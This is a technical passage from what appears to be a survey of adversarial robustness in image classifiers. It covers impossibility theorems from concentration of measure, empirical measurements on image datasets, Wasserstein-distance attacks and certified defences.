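Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could check exactly whether it made errors. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With one million, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but its boundary was wrong along most of its 500 axes and attacks succeeded. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another classifier for the same problem that resists perturbations of up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres, except on a fraction of points that shrinks exponentially with dimension. The perfect network and this classifier are both consistent with the bound, which allows a fixed distance to the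 nearest error once the error rate is exponentially small.

### From spheres to noisy data in general

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, derived the sphere result and several others from one condition on the inputs of a single class k. The condition, Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, limits how far probability has to move to turn the class distribution P into any other distribution Q:

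$$W_2(Q, P) \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)}$$

W₂ is the root-mean-square distance moved under the transport plan that minimizes it, and KL is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much Q differs from P. The constant σ acts as the noise level of the class. For a Gaussian, σ is the standard deviation in the direction where the distribution is widest.

If the classifier has error rate err on the class, define the critical radius ε* = σ√(2 ln(1/err)). Dohmatob proved that for any ε above ε*, accuracy under attack is at most

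$$\exp\!\big(-(\epsilon - \epsilon^*)^2 / 2\sigma^2\big).$$

At an error rate of 1%, the critical radius is 3.03σ, and at twice that distance, about 6σ, accuracy under attack is at most 1%. Whether 6σ is a small change depends on the shape of the data. In a round Gaussian cloud with 3,072 dimensions, a typical point lies about 55σ from the centre. If the cloud has the same width in only 20 directions and almost none in the others, a typical point lies about 4.5σ from the centre, and an attack of size 6σ can move a point across the whole class. The theorem's implications therefore depend on how many directions the data vary in, and on the ambient dimension only when the data fill it.

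Dohmatob also states a version for L-infinity in which the critical radius is smaller by a further factor of √n, but this version cannot hold for every classifier. One counterexample is a classifier that errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, on Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. It errs on 1% of inputs. Half of all inputs have a first coordinate below zero, so moving them to an error takes an L-infinity change of more than 2.33, regardless of n. The smaller radius is right for a classifier whose errors depend on an equally weighted sum of all the coordinates, because many tiny changes then add up. Real networks may well resemble that case, but the general impossibility result does not extend to small L-infinity balls.

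### Perfect classifiers

The theorems that start from an error region do not apply to a classifier without errors, but under the prediction-change definition, concentration can still make such a classifier vulnerable. Suppose a classifier uses m labels and no label covers more than half of the probability. For each label, the inputs with other labels have total probability at least 1/2, so the inputs with that label that are further than b from a change of label have probability at most α(b). Adding over the m labels shows that the prediction-change risk is at least 1 − mα(b). On the 10,000-bit hypercube with ten labels, about 155 bit flips are enough to change the label on 99% of inputs.

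Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a related bound for images whose n coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so that together they form a cube. They use the corrupted-instance definition and assume that the classifier assigns class c to at most half of the cube, and that the probability density of the class never exceeds U_c. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified or within L-2 distance ε of a successful attack, with probability at least

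$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) used the original proof to correct this to π.

If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U_c is 10, and the bound is 93% at ε = 1 and 99.9% at ε = 1.5. These figures don't depend on n, but the cube's diagonal is √n, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, so an attack of the same size becomes smaller relative to the cube as the dimension rises. Shafahi and colleagues have a similar bound for attacks that change only a few coordinates. With the same ten classes and 3,072 coordinates, changing 153 of them is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs.

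As with any corrupted-instance score, the bound for a perfect classifier measures only how close the classes are to one another. Shafahi and colleagues replace the assumption about errors with an equally restrictive one about density. If the data are localised, U_c grows exponentially with n, and the bound becomes informative only at radii that grow like √n, the same rate as the cube's diameter.

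### Finding the errors

All these theorems show that a nearby error exists, but not that an attacker could find it in a reasonable time. A defence could still work if finding the errors were computationally hard, as decrypting a message is without the key. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that this fails for inputs with independent parts under Hamming distance. Their attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

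The attacker goes through the input one part at a time, estimating at each part the probability that the input would end up in the error region if all later parts were random. If some value for the current part would raise that probability by at least about 1/√n, the attacker chooses that value. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the existing value unless it lowers the probability, in which case the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't. The attacker needs samples of the data and the values of h and c on any input, but doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

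On average, the attack changes at most (2/μ)√(n ln(2/(1 − ρ))) parts to raise the error rate from μ to ρ. This bound grows as √n, like those in the existence theorems, but with a much larger constant. Raising the error rate from 1% to 99% gives a bound of about 460√n, which is less than n only when the input has more than about 212,000 parts. The bound also guarantees nothing when the initial error rate is around 1/√n or lower, whereas the existence theorems still apply at far smaller error rates. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody leave open whether efficient attacks exist in that range, so computational hardness might still protect very accurate classifiers.

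### Two rules for new definitions

The theorems cover particular distances, but two rules extend them to many new definitions of robustness. Both rules apply when the data and the success condition stay the same and the model must still withstand every allowed change.

**A larger allowed set is no safer.** If an allowed set A(x) contains the ball B_r(x) for every input x, the risk under A is at least the risk under the ball, because the attacker can still use any successful x′ in the ball. If A(x) contains the ball for all but a fraction δ of inputs, the risk under A is at least the ball's risk minus δ. Every impossibility result for a norm ball therefore still applies when a definition adds rotations or colour shifts to that ball, even if the larger set describes attackers better.

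**A new distance inherits concentration from an old one that bounds it.** Suppose d′(x, y) ≤ L·d(x, y) for all pairs of inputs. Every point within b of a set under d is then within Lb of it under d′, so

$$\alpha'(Lb) \le \alpha(b).$$

If a ball of radius r fails under the old distance, the ball of radius Lr fails under the new one.

The inherited radius matters only if it is small compared with typical distances in the new space. On the cube, this is true for some norms but not for others. If inputs are uniformly random and the error rate is 1%, the expansion bound of Shafahi and colleagues implies that half of all inputs are within an L-2 distance of 0.93 from an error. With 3,072 coordinates, the second rule gives the following radii for the other norms.

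| Norm | L relative to L-2 | Radius at which half the inputs fail | Typical distance between two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-2 | 1 | 0.93 | 23 |
| L-1 | √n = 55 | 51 | 1,024 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In L-1 the inherited radius is about 5% of a typical distance, so the impossibility result still holds. In L-infinity the radius is nearly the full range of a pixel, so the rule is valid but useless. A better proof wouldn't help much, because if a classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 0.99, half of all inputs are at least 0.49 from an error, whatever the dimension.

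The same comparison applies to distances that a neural network computes. If the network stretches differences between inputs by at most a factor of L, the second rule holds with that L. For a deep network, the usual upper bound on L is the product of its layers' largest stretching factors, which can be large enough to make the inherited radius meaningless.

Dohmatob applies the second rule to data instead of distances. Suppose the inputs come from applying a map to a concentrated source with noise level σ. If the map stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the inputs have noise level at most Lσ. The cube result follows from the Gaussian one in this way, with L = 0.40. An argument by Fawzi and colleagues about images from generative models also follows from the Gaussian result in this way.

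### What a definition has to change

A definition can avoid these theorems only by removing one of their premises. One way is to exclude part of the ball, but this works only if the excluded part contains the errors. Suppose an attacker on the 10,000-bit hypercube may flip any number of bits, but only from a fixed list of 1,000. If the classifier's errors depend entirely on the other 9,000 bits, its risk stays at 1%, although 117 freely chosen flips would raise it to 50%. If the errors depend entirely on the listed bits, the attacker can cause an error on every input. The restriction makes a robust classifier possible, but the designer still has to build it.

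Another way is to change which alterations the classifier must withstand or what counts as success. The hypercube result no longer holds if the classifier must withstand only most changes, because flipping 117 randomly chosen bits of a uniformly random string gives another uniformly random string, which falls in the error region exactly 1% of the time. Changing the success condition helps if it removes most of the points that count as failures. Letting the classifier abstain could do this, if abstentions on altered inputs count as successes. Switching between the prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions removes too few points, since each definition has its own impossibility theorem.

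The remaining way around the theorems is to restrict the guarantee to data that do not concentrate. The theorems don't apply to such data, so robustness is possible but not ensured. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that real image classes are strongly localised, and Zhao thinks the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Dohmatob hopes that rethinking the constraints on attackers might soften the impossibility results, by analogy with coding theory, where changing the constraints on a communication channel changes how much information it can carry. Dohmatob suggests that the usual attack models, which use L-p norms and allow unlimited queries, may be unrealistic, and proposes studying small deformations as one alternative.

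The two rules support only part of this hope. A new constraint does not help, however realistic it is, if it still admits a ball that is known to fail. Replacing the norm with another distance does not help either if the new distance is at most a modest multiple of the old one and the radii stay large enough to be useful. Allowing only small deformations of the original image is more promising because it excludes most of the points in a norm ball. Neither rule covers limits on queries, which make nearby errors harder to find but do not remove them. The value of these limits therefore depends on the attacker's search method, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack succeeds with a polynomial number of queries when the inputs have independent parts.

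## Whether real images meet the conditions of the impossibility theorems

The impossibility theorems assume that inputs are spread fairly evenly over their space. Photographs are not, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, while almost every list of 3,072 random pixel values looks like static. Researchers first measured how far real images depart from this assumption using handwritten digits and very small photographs, and in 2026 they did so at higher resolutions. The theorems' conditions mostly fail for the images they tested, but the networks that classify those images are still easy to attack.

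### Enlarging digits

Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of dimension from that of the data by enlarging MNIST digits. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the ambient dimension by b² but adds no information.

They proved that enlarging the digits doesn't change the best achievable robustness. A classifier for the enlarged digits can also classify the originals if they are enlarged first. Enlargement turns a change of L-2 length ε into one of length bε, so a classifier that withstands changes of length bε on the enlarged digits also withstands changes of length ε on the originals. Conversely, a classifier for the originals can classify enlarged digits by first averaging each block, which shrinks a change of length bε to at most ε. An enlarged image is itself b times as long in L-2, so attacks have the same relative size at every resolution.

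Networks trained the ordinary way did not reach this limit, and those trained on larger digits were much easier to fool. With adversarial training, the attack length needed to fool a network roughly doubled when the digits went from 28 to 56 pixels wide, and again from 56 to 112, as the theorem predicts.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56-by-56-pixel images of digits, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so ambient dimension cannot explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the greater variety of photographs, which lowers the maximum density U_c in their theorem, but they did not measure U_c.

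### Searching for errors that are hard to reach

The expansion theorem can be tested on real data by finding how slowly an error region can grow. For an error rate α and an attack radius ε, the quantity of interest is

$$h(\alpha,\epsilon) = \min\{\mu(E_\epsilon) : \mu(E) \ge \alpha\},$$

the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of an error region of size α. Any region that someone finds puts an upper limit on h. If a region holds 5% of images and its expansion holds 18%, then concentration alone cannot force a classifier with a 5% error rate to have a risk above 18%.

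Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h from samples. Nobody can search every possible region, so for L-infinity they considered only regions made up of everything outside a limited number of boxes. Their algorithm found dense clusters of training images, put boxes around them and treated the rest of the space as the error region. They proved that the estimate from the best region of this kind approaches the true minimum as the numbers of boxes and samples grow together, but the algorithm does not necessarily find that region.

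Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a half space, the region on one side of a flat cut. For a round Gaussian cloud, half spaces are the regions that grow most slowly under L-2. They looked for cuts along directions in which the images vary widely. On 784-dimensional Gaussian data with a known answer of 84.13%, their method found 84.18%, while every region the box method found expanded to cover all the data.

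| | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 1.15% grows to 7.24% | 5.94% grows to 18.13% |
| Flat cuts (Prescott and colleagues) | 1.25% grows to 1.75% | 5.22% grows to 6.28% |
| Error of an adversarially trained network under attack | 10.70% | 52.96% |

Mądry and colleagues trained the network in the last row. Its ordinary error rate on CIFAR-10 was 12.7%, so comparing it with a 5% region is unfair. When Mahloujifar and colleagues matched the ordinary error rates more closely, the figure for their region rose from 14.22% to 29.21%, still far below the network's 52.96%. On digits, the matched figure was 8.28%, which suggested that the network was already close to the limit. The flat cuts later showed that this limit was much too pessimistic.

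Average brightness shows why a cut can grow so slowly. Suppose a classifier errs on the darkest 5% of photographs. An attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255, or 0.031, can lower the average brightness by at most 0.031, so they can reach the error region only from images that are already nearly that dark. If the 3,072 pixel values were independent and random, average brightness would have a standard deviation of only 0.005, and the attacker could reach the error region from almost every image. In photographs, pixels brighten and darken together, so the average varies much more.

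These estimates show that slow-growing error regions exist, but not that anyone can learn a classifier with such a region, because the construction assumes correct answers everywhere else. The gap between the estimates and trained classifiers has narrowed since 2021 but remains large. Even the CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues fails on about 26% of images under attack.

### What a robust classifier requires of the data

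Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They use the corrupted-instance definition with L-2 attacks of size ε, and scale the input space to a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. A class with distribution q is localised if some set S satisfies

$$q(S) \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C e^{-n\epsilon}.$$

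Nearly all of the class then lies in an exponentially small part of the space. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", a term that is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.

Their first theorem is that if a classifier has robust risk of at most δ, at least one class must be localised. The constant C is the volume of A, the region where the classifier gives that class's label. At least 1 − δ of the class must lie at safe points, whose whole ε-ball is inside A. Expanding the set of safe points by ε therefore never leaves A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a minimum volume for an expanded set, then yields

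$$\mathrm{Vol}(\text{safe points}) \le (1-\epsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \le e^{-n\epsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the safe points fill less than 10^−140 of A, and nearly the whole class has to lie among them.

The theorem allows trivial cases. If 95% of images are dogs, a classifier that labels every image "dog" has a robust risk of 5%, and A is the whole space.

The second theorem adds separation to localisation, which is not sufficient alone because two classes could occupy the same small set. If each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class, and at most γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has robust risk of at most δ + γ. This classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k and more than ε from every other class's set. An input in S_k that is more than 2ε from the other sets keeps its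 label after a move of length ε, because it is still within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others.

This second proof uses the distance between the sets but not their dimension. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, coordinates run from −1 to 1. The first coordinate is almost exactly zero in one class, the second is almost exactly zero in the other, and each class's other coordinates are random. Each class therefore varies freely in n − 1 directions, yet a simple rule has a robust risk of only about 2ε for any n, because only inputs whose first two coordinates are both near zero are vulnerable.

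Pal and colleagues also built a digit classifier that uses the structure of its training data. For each input, it selects a few training images by solving an optimisation problem, then answers by majority vote among them. The selection stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the input, so the certificate can extend much further in some directions than others. The classifier is about 97% accurate on ordinary digits. Its certificates are hard to compare with the usual ones because computing the largest L-2 ball inside the polyhedron is impractical in high dimension.

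People recognise photographs robustly, so Pal and colleagues infer that natural image classes are probably localised.

### Localisation and attacks at higher resolution

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested that inference in June 2026 on three collections of images. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators, and the task is to name the generator. For each collection, they shrank the same high-resolution originals to several sizes, which changed the dimension but not the subject matter.

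To measure localisation, they fitted a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies most. Their measure is

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{n},$$

so e^−λ is the geometric mean of the box's side lengths, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

| Average λ per class | 32 px | 48 px | 64 px | 96 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
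| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05. Volume would fall exponentially with dimension even if λ were constant, and here λ rises, so the volume falls faster. Enlarged digits suggest that this happens because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, so the space gains many directions in which the images hardly vary.

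The exact values are less certain than the trend. A box needs more images than dimensions to have any volume, and 96 by 96 colour images have 27,648 dimensions. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. With so few images per dimension, the sample looks flatter than the class is. This effect would add only about 0.4 to λ at 96 pixels for independent Gaussian data, but it may be larger here because a hundred altered copies of each of 300 photographs are far from independent. The box may also leave out parts of the class that the sample missed.

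These values make the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues useless for such images. If a class fills its box, its maximum density is at least e^{nλ}. Writing γ for the mean squared change per pixel value, the lower limit on the share of inputs that are misclassified or open to attack becomes

$$1 - \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}\,e^{-n(\pi\gamma-\lambda)}.$$

VegSeed at 32 pixels has n = 3,072 and λ = 0.80. An attack with γ = 0.0001 changes pixels by an average of about 1% of their range. Then nπγ is about 1 and nλ is about 2,458, so the exponent is +2,457. The formula gives 1 minus roughly 10^1066, which is negative and so sets no limit. If λ were 0, the formula would give 89% for the same attack. The bound becomes informative only when πγ exceeds about λ, which here means changing pixels by half their full range.

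Shafahi and colleagues anticipated data of this kind and proposed adding random noise to each image, so that even a perfectly thin class has some volume. But small noise isn't enough to make the bound useful. With noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, a very thin class still has a density of about 16^n, so the bound is informative only for changes of about 94% of a pixel's range.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured how large a change attacks need in practice. They trained 192 networks, covering every combination of the three collections, four resolutions, four architectures and four defences (none, JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training). For each network, they searched for the smallest change that fooled it on each image, then recorded the mean squared change sufficient for 90% of images. The table gives this figure, in millionths, for the most robust network in each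 case.

| | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

As resolution rises, the distortion per pixel falls about 15-fold for VegSeed, 6-fold for Food-30 and more than 20-fold for ResynthDB. But the total L-2 length of the VegSeed attack rises from 2.9 to 4.6 over the same range, so an L-2 ball of fixed radius would make higher-resolution networks look more robust, even though they are more fragile relative to the size of their images.

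The averaging argument for enlarged digits suggests that the fall is not a fundamental limit. A classifier for 256-pixel images could first shrink each one to 64 pixels, then use the 64-pixel network. Averaging blocks of pixels never increases the mean squared change, so on VegSeed an attacker would still need a mean squared change of roughly 667 millionths, compared with 74 millionths for the best network trained at 256 pixels. The classifier would lose accuracy, since networks trained on smaller images typically classified clean images less well.

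Forcing one particular wrong label requires a larger change to the image than causing any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but often not much larger. On VegSeed, the average mean squared change was 3.8 times that of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. The ratio fell less on Food-30 and showed no steady trend on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that the extra change, relative to an untargeted attack, vanishes as dimension grows, but the proof assumes bounded density, and their own measurements cast doubt on that assumption. They leave open whether the vulnerability comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks.

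### How much of the space a network gives to each class

Salvatore and colleagues argued in March 2026 that researchers should examine the networks. They studied the class region, the set of inputs to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from images of random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the network's confidence in that class until it passed 90%.

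They estimated the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances v₁, v₂, … along the principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\sum_j v_j)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}.$$

A variance-based estimate of dimension equals k when k directions share the variance equally. The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours, because these distances become more nearly equal as dimension rises.

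For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For an undefended ImageNet network at 224 by 224 pixels, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results, and its region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

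A simple model suggests how large regions could cause vulnerability. Suppose a class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube, and R is the root mean square of its half-widths. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2.$$

Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance, the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones, so the distance itself fell from about 22 to 7. A distance of 7 is still four times the largest L-2 change that the usual 8/255 ball permits, so the model accounts for a trend but not for successful attacks at that radius.

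Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions, which lay further from random noise. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still 25 times the figure for photographs. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from noise, but only for classes with participation ratios of 140 or less. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, every class had a ratio of at least 1,397 and the samples looked like noise. A smaller comparison on ImageNet found the same correlation.

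Both dimension estimates have limits. Strictly, every class region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network more than 90% confident at one point is also more than 90% confident at all points close enough to it. The estimates describe how widely the region spreads in different directions. The participation ratio ignores overall size, so a tiny ball would score 3,072 while lying far from almost every image. The ratio is low for photographs partly because a few broad patterns, such as overall brightness, account for most of their variance, and ten numbers are not enough to reproduce a photograph. The number of samples the neighbour method needs grows exponentially with dimension, and its estimates were still rising at a million samples.

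The sampling method also makes the two main findings overlap. If a tiny adjustment to noise is enough for a network to classify it confidently as a cat, the sample is still almost pure noise and keeps the noise's spread in every direction. A high participation ratio and a short distance from noise then largely measure the same thing. The link with robust accuracy is more informative, because Salvatore and colleagues took those scores from separate attacks on real photographs. It is still a correlation, and none of the networks had been trained specifically to shrink its class regions.

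### Three dimensions to keep apart

The word "dimension" can therefore refer to the space, the data or the classifier. The table uses participation ratios for the last three rows.

| | 32 by 32 photographs | 224 by 224 photographs | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension | 3,072 | 150,528 | Resolution |
| Data of one class | about 10 | about 20 | The task and the images |
| Class region, undefended network | about 3,060 | above 130,000 | Training |
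| Class region, most robust networks | about 250 | lower than undefended | Training |

A norm ball lets the attacker move in every ambient direction, including the thousands in which photographs hardly vary. An undefended network's class regions extend in nearly all of those directions, so the attacker can use them even though the data are low-dimensional. A new definition can exclude those directions from the set of allowed perturbations, but this does not change how the network behaves there. Adversarial training changes the class regions while keeping the same allowed set. A definition whose guarantee depends on the dimension of the data has to exclude those directions, change the class regions, or let the classifier abstain on inputs far from the data.

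## Wasserstein distance and the limits of certificates based on random noise

L-p norms compare two images pixel by pixel and ignore where the pixels are. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can therefore be a very large change in L-2, although a person would hardly notice it. Wasserstein distance instead measures how much light has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) proposed using it to define the set of allowed perturbations.

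### The cost of moving light

Scale two images x and x′ so that the pixel values of each add up to 1. A transport plan Π moves an amount Π_ij of light from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the distance between those pixels. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns x into x′:

$$W_1(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j$$

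Take a row of six pixels with all its light in the second one.

| Change | Wasserstein-1 | L-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All the light moves one pixel | 1 | 1.41 |
| All the light moves four pixels | 4 | 1.41 |
| 40% of the light moves four pixels | 1.6 | 0.57 |

Two images that each have pixel values summing to 1 can be at most 1.41 apart in L-2 distance. The one-pixel shift is therefore the largest possible change in L-2, but the smallest of the three changes in Wasserstein distance.

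The scaling is necessary because a transport plan moves light around an image without changing the total amount. A Wasserstein attacker therefore cannot brighten or darken the whole picture, which even a small L-infinity ball permits. For colour images, Wong and colleagues also prevent light from moving between colour channels.

### Attacking within a Wasserstein ball

The usual multi-step attack is harder to run here, because returning to a Wasserstein ball after each step means solving an optimisation problem over all transport plans. A plan for a 32 by 32 grid has about a million entries. Wong and colleagues find an approximate solution as follows:

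1. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Call the result w.
2. Look for the image z closest to w in L-2 that some plan can produce from x at a cost of at most ε.
3. Add an entropy term to the problem, which favours plans that spread light over many routes. The best plan then has the form Π_ij = a_i b_j exp(−ψC_ij − 1), where ψ acts as a price on distance.
4. Adjust the a_i so that the plan removes the right amount of light from each pixel of x, then the b_j so that the right amount arrives at each pixel of z. Raise ψ if the plan costs too much and lower it if it costs too little. Repeat until the values settle.
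5. Continue the attack from z.

The adjustments in step 4 are a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard method for approximating transport costs. The approximation affects how close z is to w, but z always lies inside the ball. Letting light move only within a 5 by 5 neighbourhood cuts the million entries to about 26,000. Step 4 then takes 30 to 40 rounds, and each round takes about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images.

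At a radius of 0.1, an attacker can move 10% of the light by one pixel. Wong and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Unaltered images | Attacked at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.7% | 3% |
| Certified for L-infinity changes up to 2/255 | 66% | 61% |
| Adversarially trained on Wasserstein attacks | 80.7% | 76% |

A radius of 0.01 was enough to fool the standard network on a quarter of the images. On handwritten digits, an attack needed a radius of 0.5 to succeed half the time, and turning every pixel fully black or white beforehand helped only slightly. The second row is a partial exception to the rule that robustness to one kind of change is little evidence of robustness to another, though that network was much less accurate before any attack. A search without the 5 by 5 restriction might lower all the accuracies under attack.

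### Certificates from flows between neighbouring pixels

Many certification methods start with the range of values each pixel can take, then work out the range of each later quantity in the network. Wong and colleagues point out that this fails for Wasserstein balls. Moving all of one pixel's light to its neighbours produces an image only a small Wasserstein distance from the original, so any single pixel can go to an extreme. The method then has to allow for all the pixels reaching their extremes at once, although the resulting image would be much further than ε from the original.

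Levine and Feizi (2019) avoided the problem in *Wasserstein Smoothing* by describing changes as flows. A flow δ gives the net amount of light that crosses each border between adjacent pixels. Light that travels four pixels crosses four borders, so the second change in the six-pixel example is a flow of (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), with an L-1 norm of 4. In general,

$$W_1(x,x') = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_1,$$

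where the minimum covers all flows that turn x into x′. The formula is exact when C counts horizontal and vertical steps. For straight-line distance, dividing the certified radius by √2 is enough to keep the guarantee valid.

A Wasserstein certificate therefore needs only an L-1 certificate in the space of flows, and randomised smoothing can supply one. Levine and Feizi add random flows with standard deviation σ to the image many times and let the classifier vote on the results. If the winning label receives a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

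$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

can alter the outcome, in straight-line Wasserstein distance. Noise in the flows also does less damage than noise in the pixels. In a patch of k by k pixels, independent pixel noise gives the total brightness a variance of k²σ². Flows inside the patch cancel out, so flow noise gives it a variance of only 4kσ², from the flows across its edge.

On digits, the best median certified radius was 0.0132, compared with 0.0062 for pixel noise. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.000223, for a smoothed classifier with 77.6% accuracy. That radius allows about 0.02% of the light to move by one pixel, while the attacks in the table could move 10%. On digits, the median radius at which attacks succeeded was about a hundred times the certified one, so either the certificates are very conservative or the attacks are weak.

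The dimension does not appear in the formula for ρ, but the number of pixels limits how much noise a classifier can tolerate. A bright pixel in a digit holds roughly 1% of the image's light. In a photograph, where nearly every pixel is lit, an average pixel holds 0.1% or less. The best noise levels were therefore 0.01 for digits and 0.0002 for photographs. With the 10,000 noisy copies that Levine and Feizi used, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 2σ.

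Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, use flows without noise. Turning a flow into an image is a linear operation plus a constant, so they merge it with the first layer of the network. The result is an ordinary network that takes flows as input, and existing L-1 certification methods apply to it. The merged weights are differences between the original weights of adjacent pixels. A change of Wasserstein size ε therefore changes a first-layer unit by at most ε times the largest such difference, regardless of the number of pixels.

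Some flows would leave a pixel with negative light. Excluding them improved the certificate of a simple linear classifier by a factor of about 1.6. For a three-layer digit network, Wegel and colleagues obtained certified radii about four times those from smoothing. Their method scales poorly with network depth, whereas smoothing certificates do not depend on depth.

### What Wasserstein balls inherit

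Half the L-1 distance between two images of equal total light is the amount of light that has to move. It moves at least one pixel and at most the grid's diameter D, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x-x'\|_1 \;\le\; W_1(x,x') \;\le\; \tfrac{D}{2}\,\|x-x'\|_1.$$

For a 32 by 32 grid, D is 43.8. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 contains every image with the same total light within an L-1 distance of 0.0046 of the original. By the first inheritance rule, a classifier that fails on this small L-1 ball also fails on the Wasserstein ball, provided the attack keeps the total light unchanged. The Wasserstein ball also lies entirely within an L-1 distance of 0.2, so an L-1 certificate of radius 0.2 is also a Wasserstein certificate of radius 0.1. Levine and Feizi obtained their comparison figures for pixel noise this way.

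The impossibility theorems also give radii for Wasserstein distance, but these are too large to be useful. The second rule multiplies the theorems' L-1 radii by D/2, or about 22 for 32 by 32 images. For images of random grey noise at that size and an error rate of 1%, the Wasserstein radius at which half the images fail is about 1.3 pixels, before any allowance for scaling the images to equal light. But two such images are typically less than one pixel apart, because noise has bright and dark pixels side by side, so the surplus light only has to move a short way.

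A better proof would not help much. Suppose a classifier errs only on the 1% of noise images whose centre of brightness lies furthest to the right. Changing an image moves this centre by at most the Wasserstein distance between the old image and the new one. The centre's horizontal position has a standard deviation of a sixth of a pixel, so half of all images are at least 0.39 pixels from an error. That is a large part of the typical distance between two images. Concentration of measure therefore does not rule out robustness in Wasserstein distance, even for random noise, and the small certified radii come from the method of proof.

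### How a vote becomes a certificate

Randomised smoothing works with any base classifier, including a very large network, because it uses only the network's answers. For L-2, the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every change of L-2 length less than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

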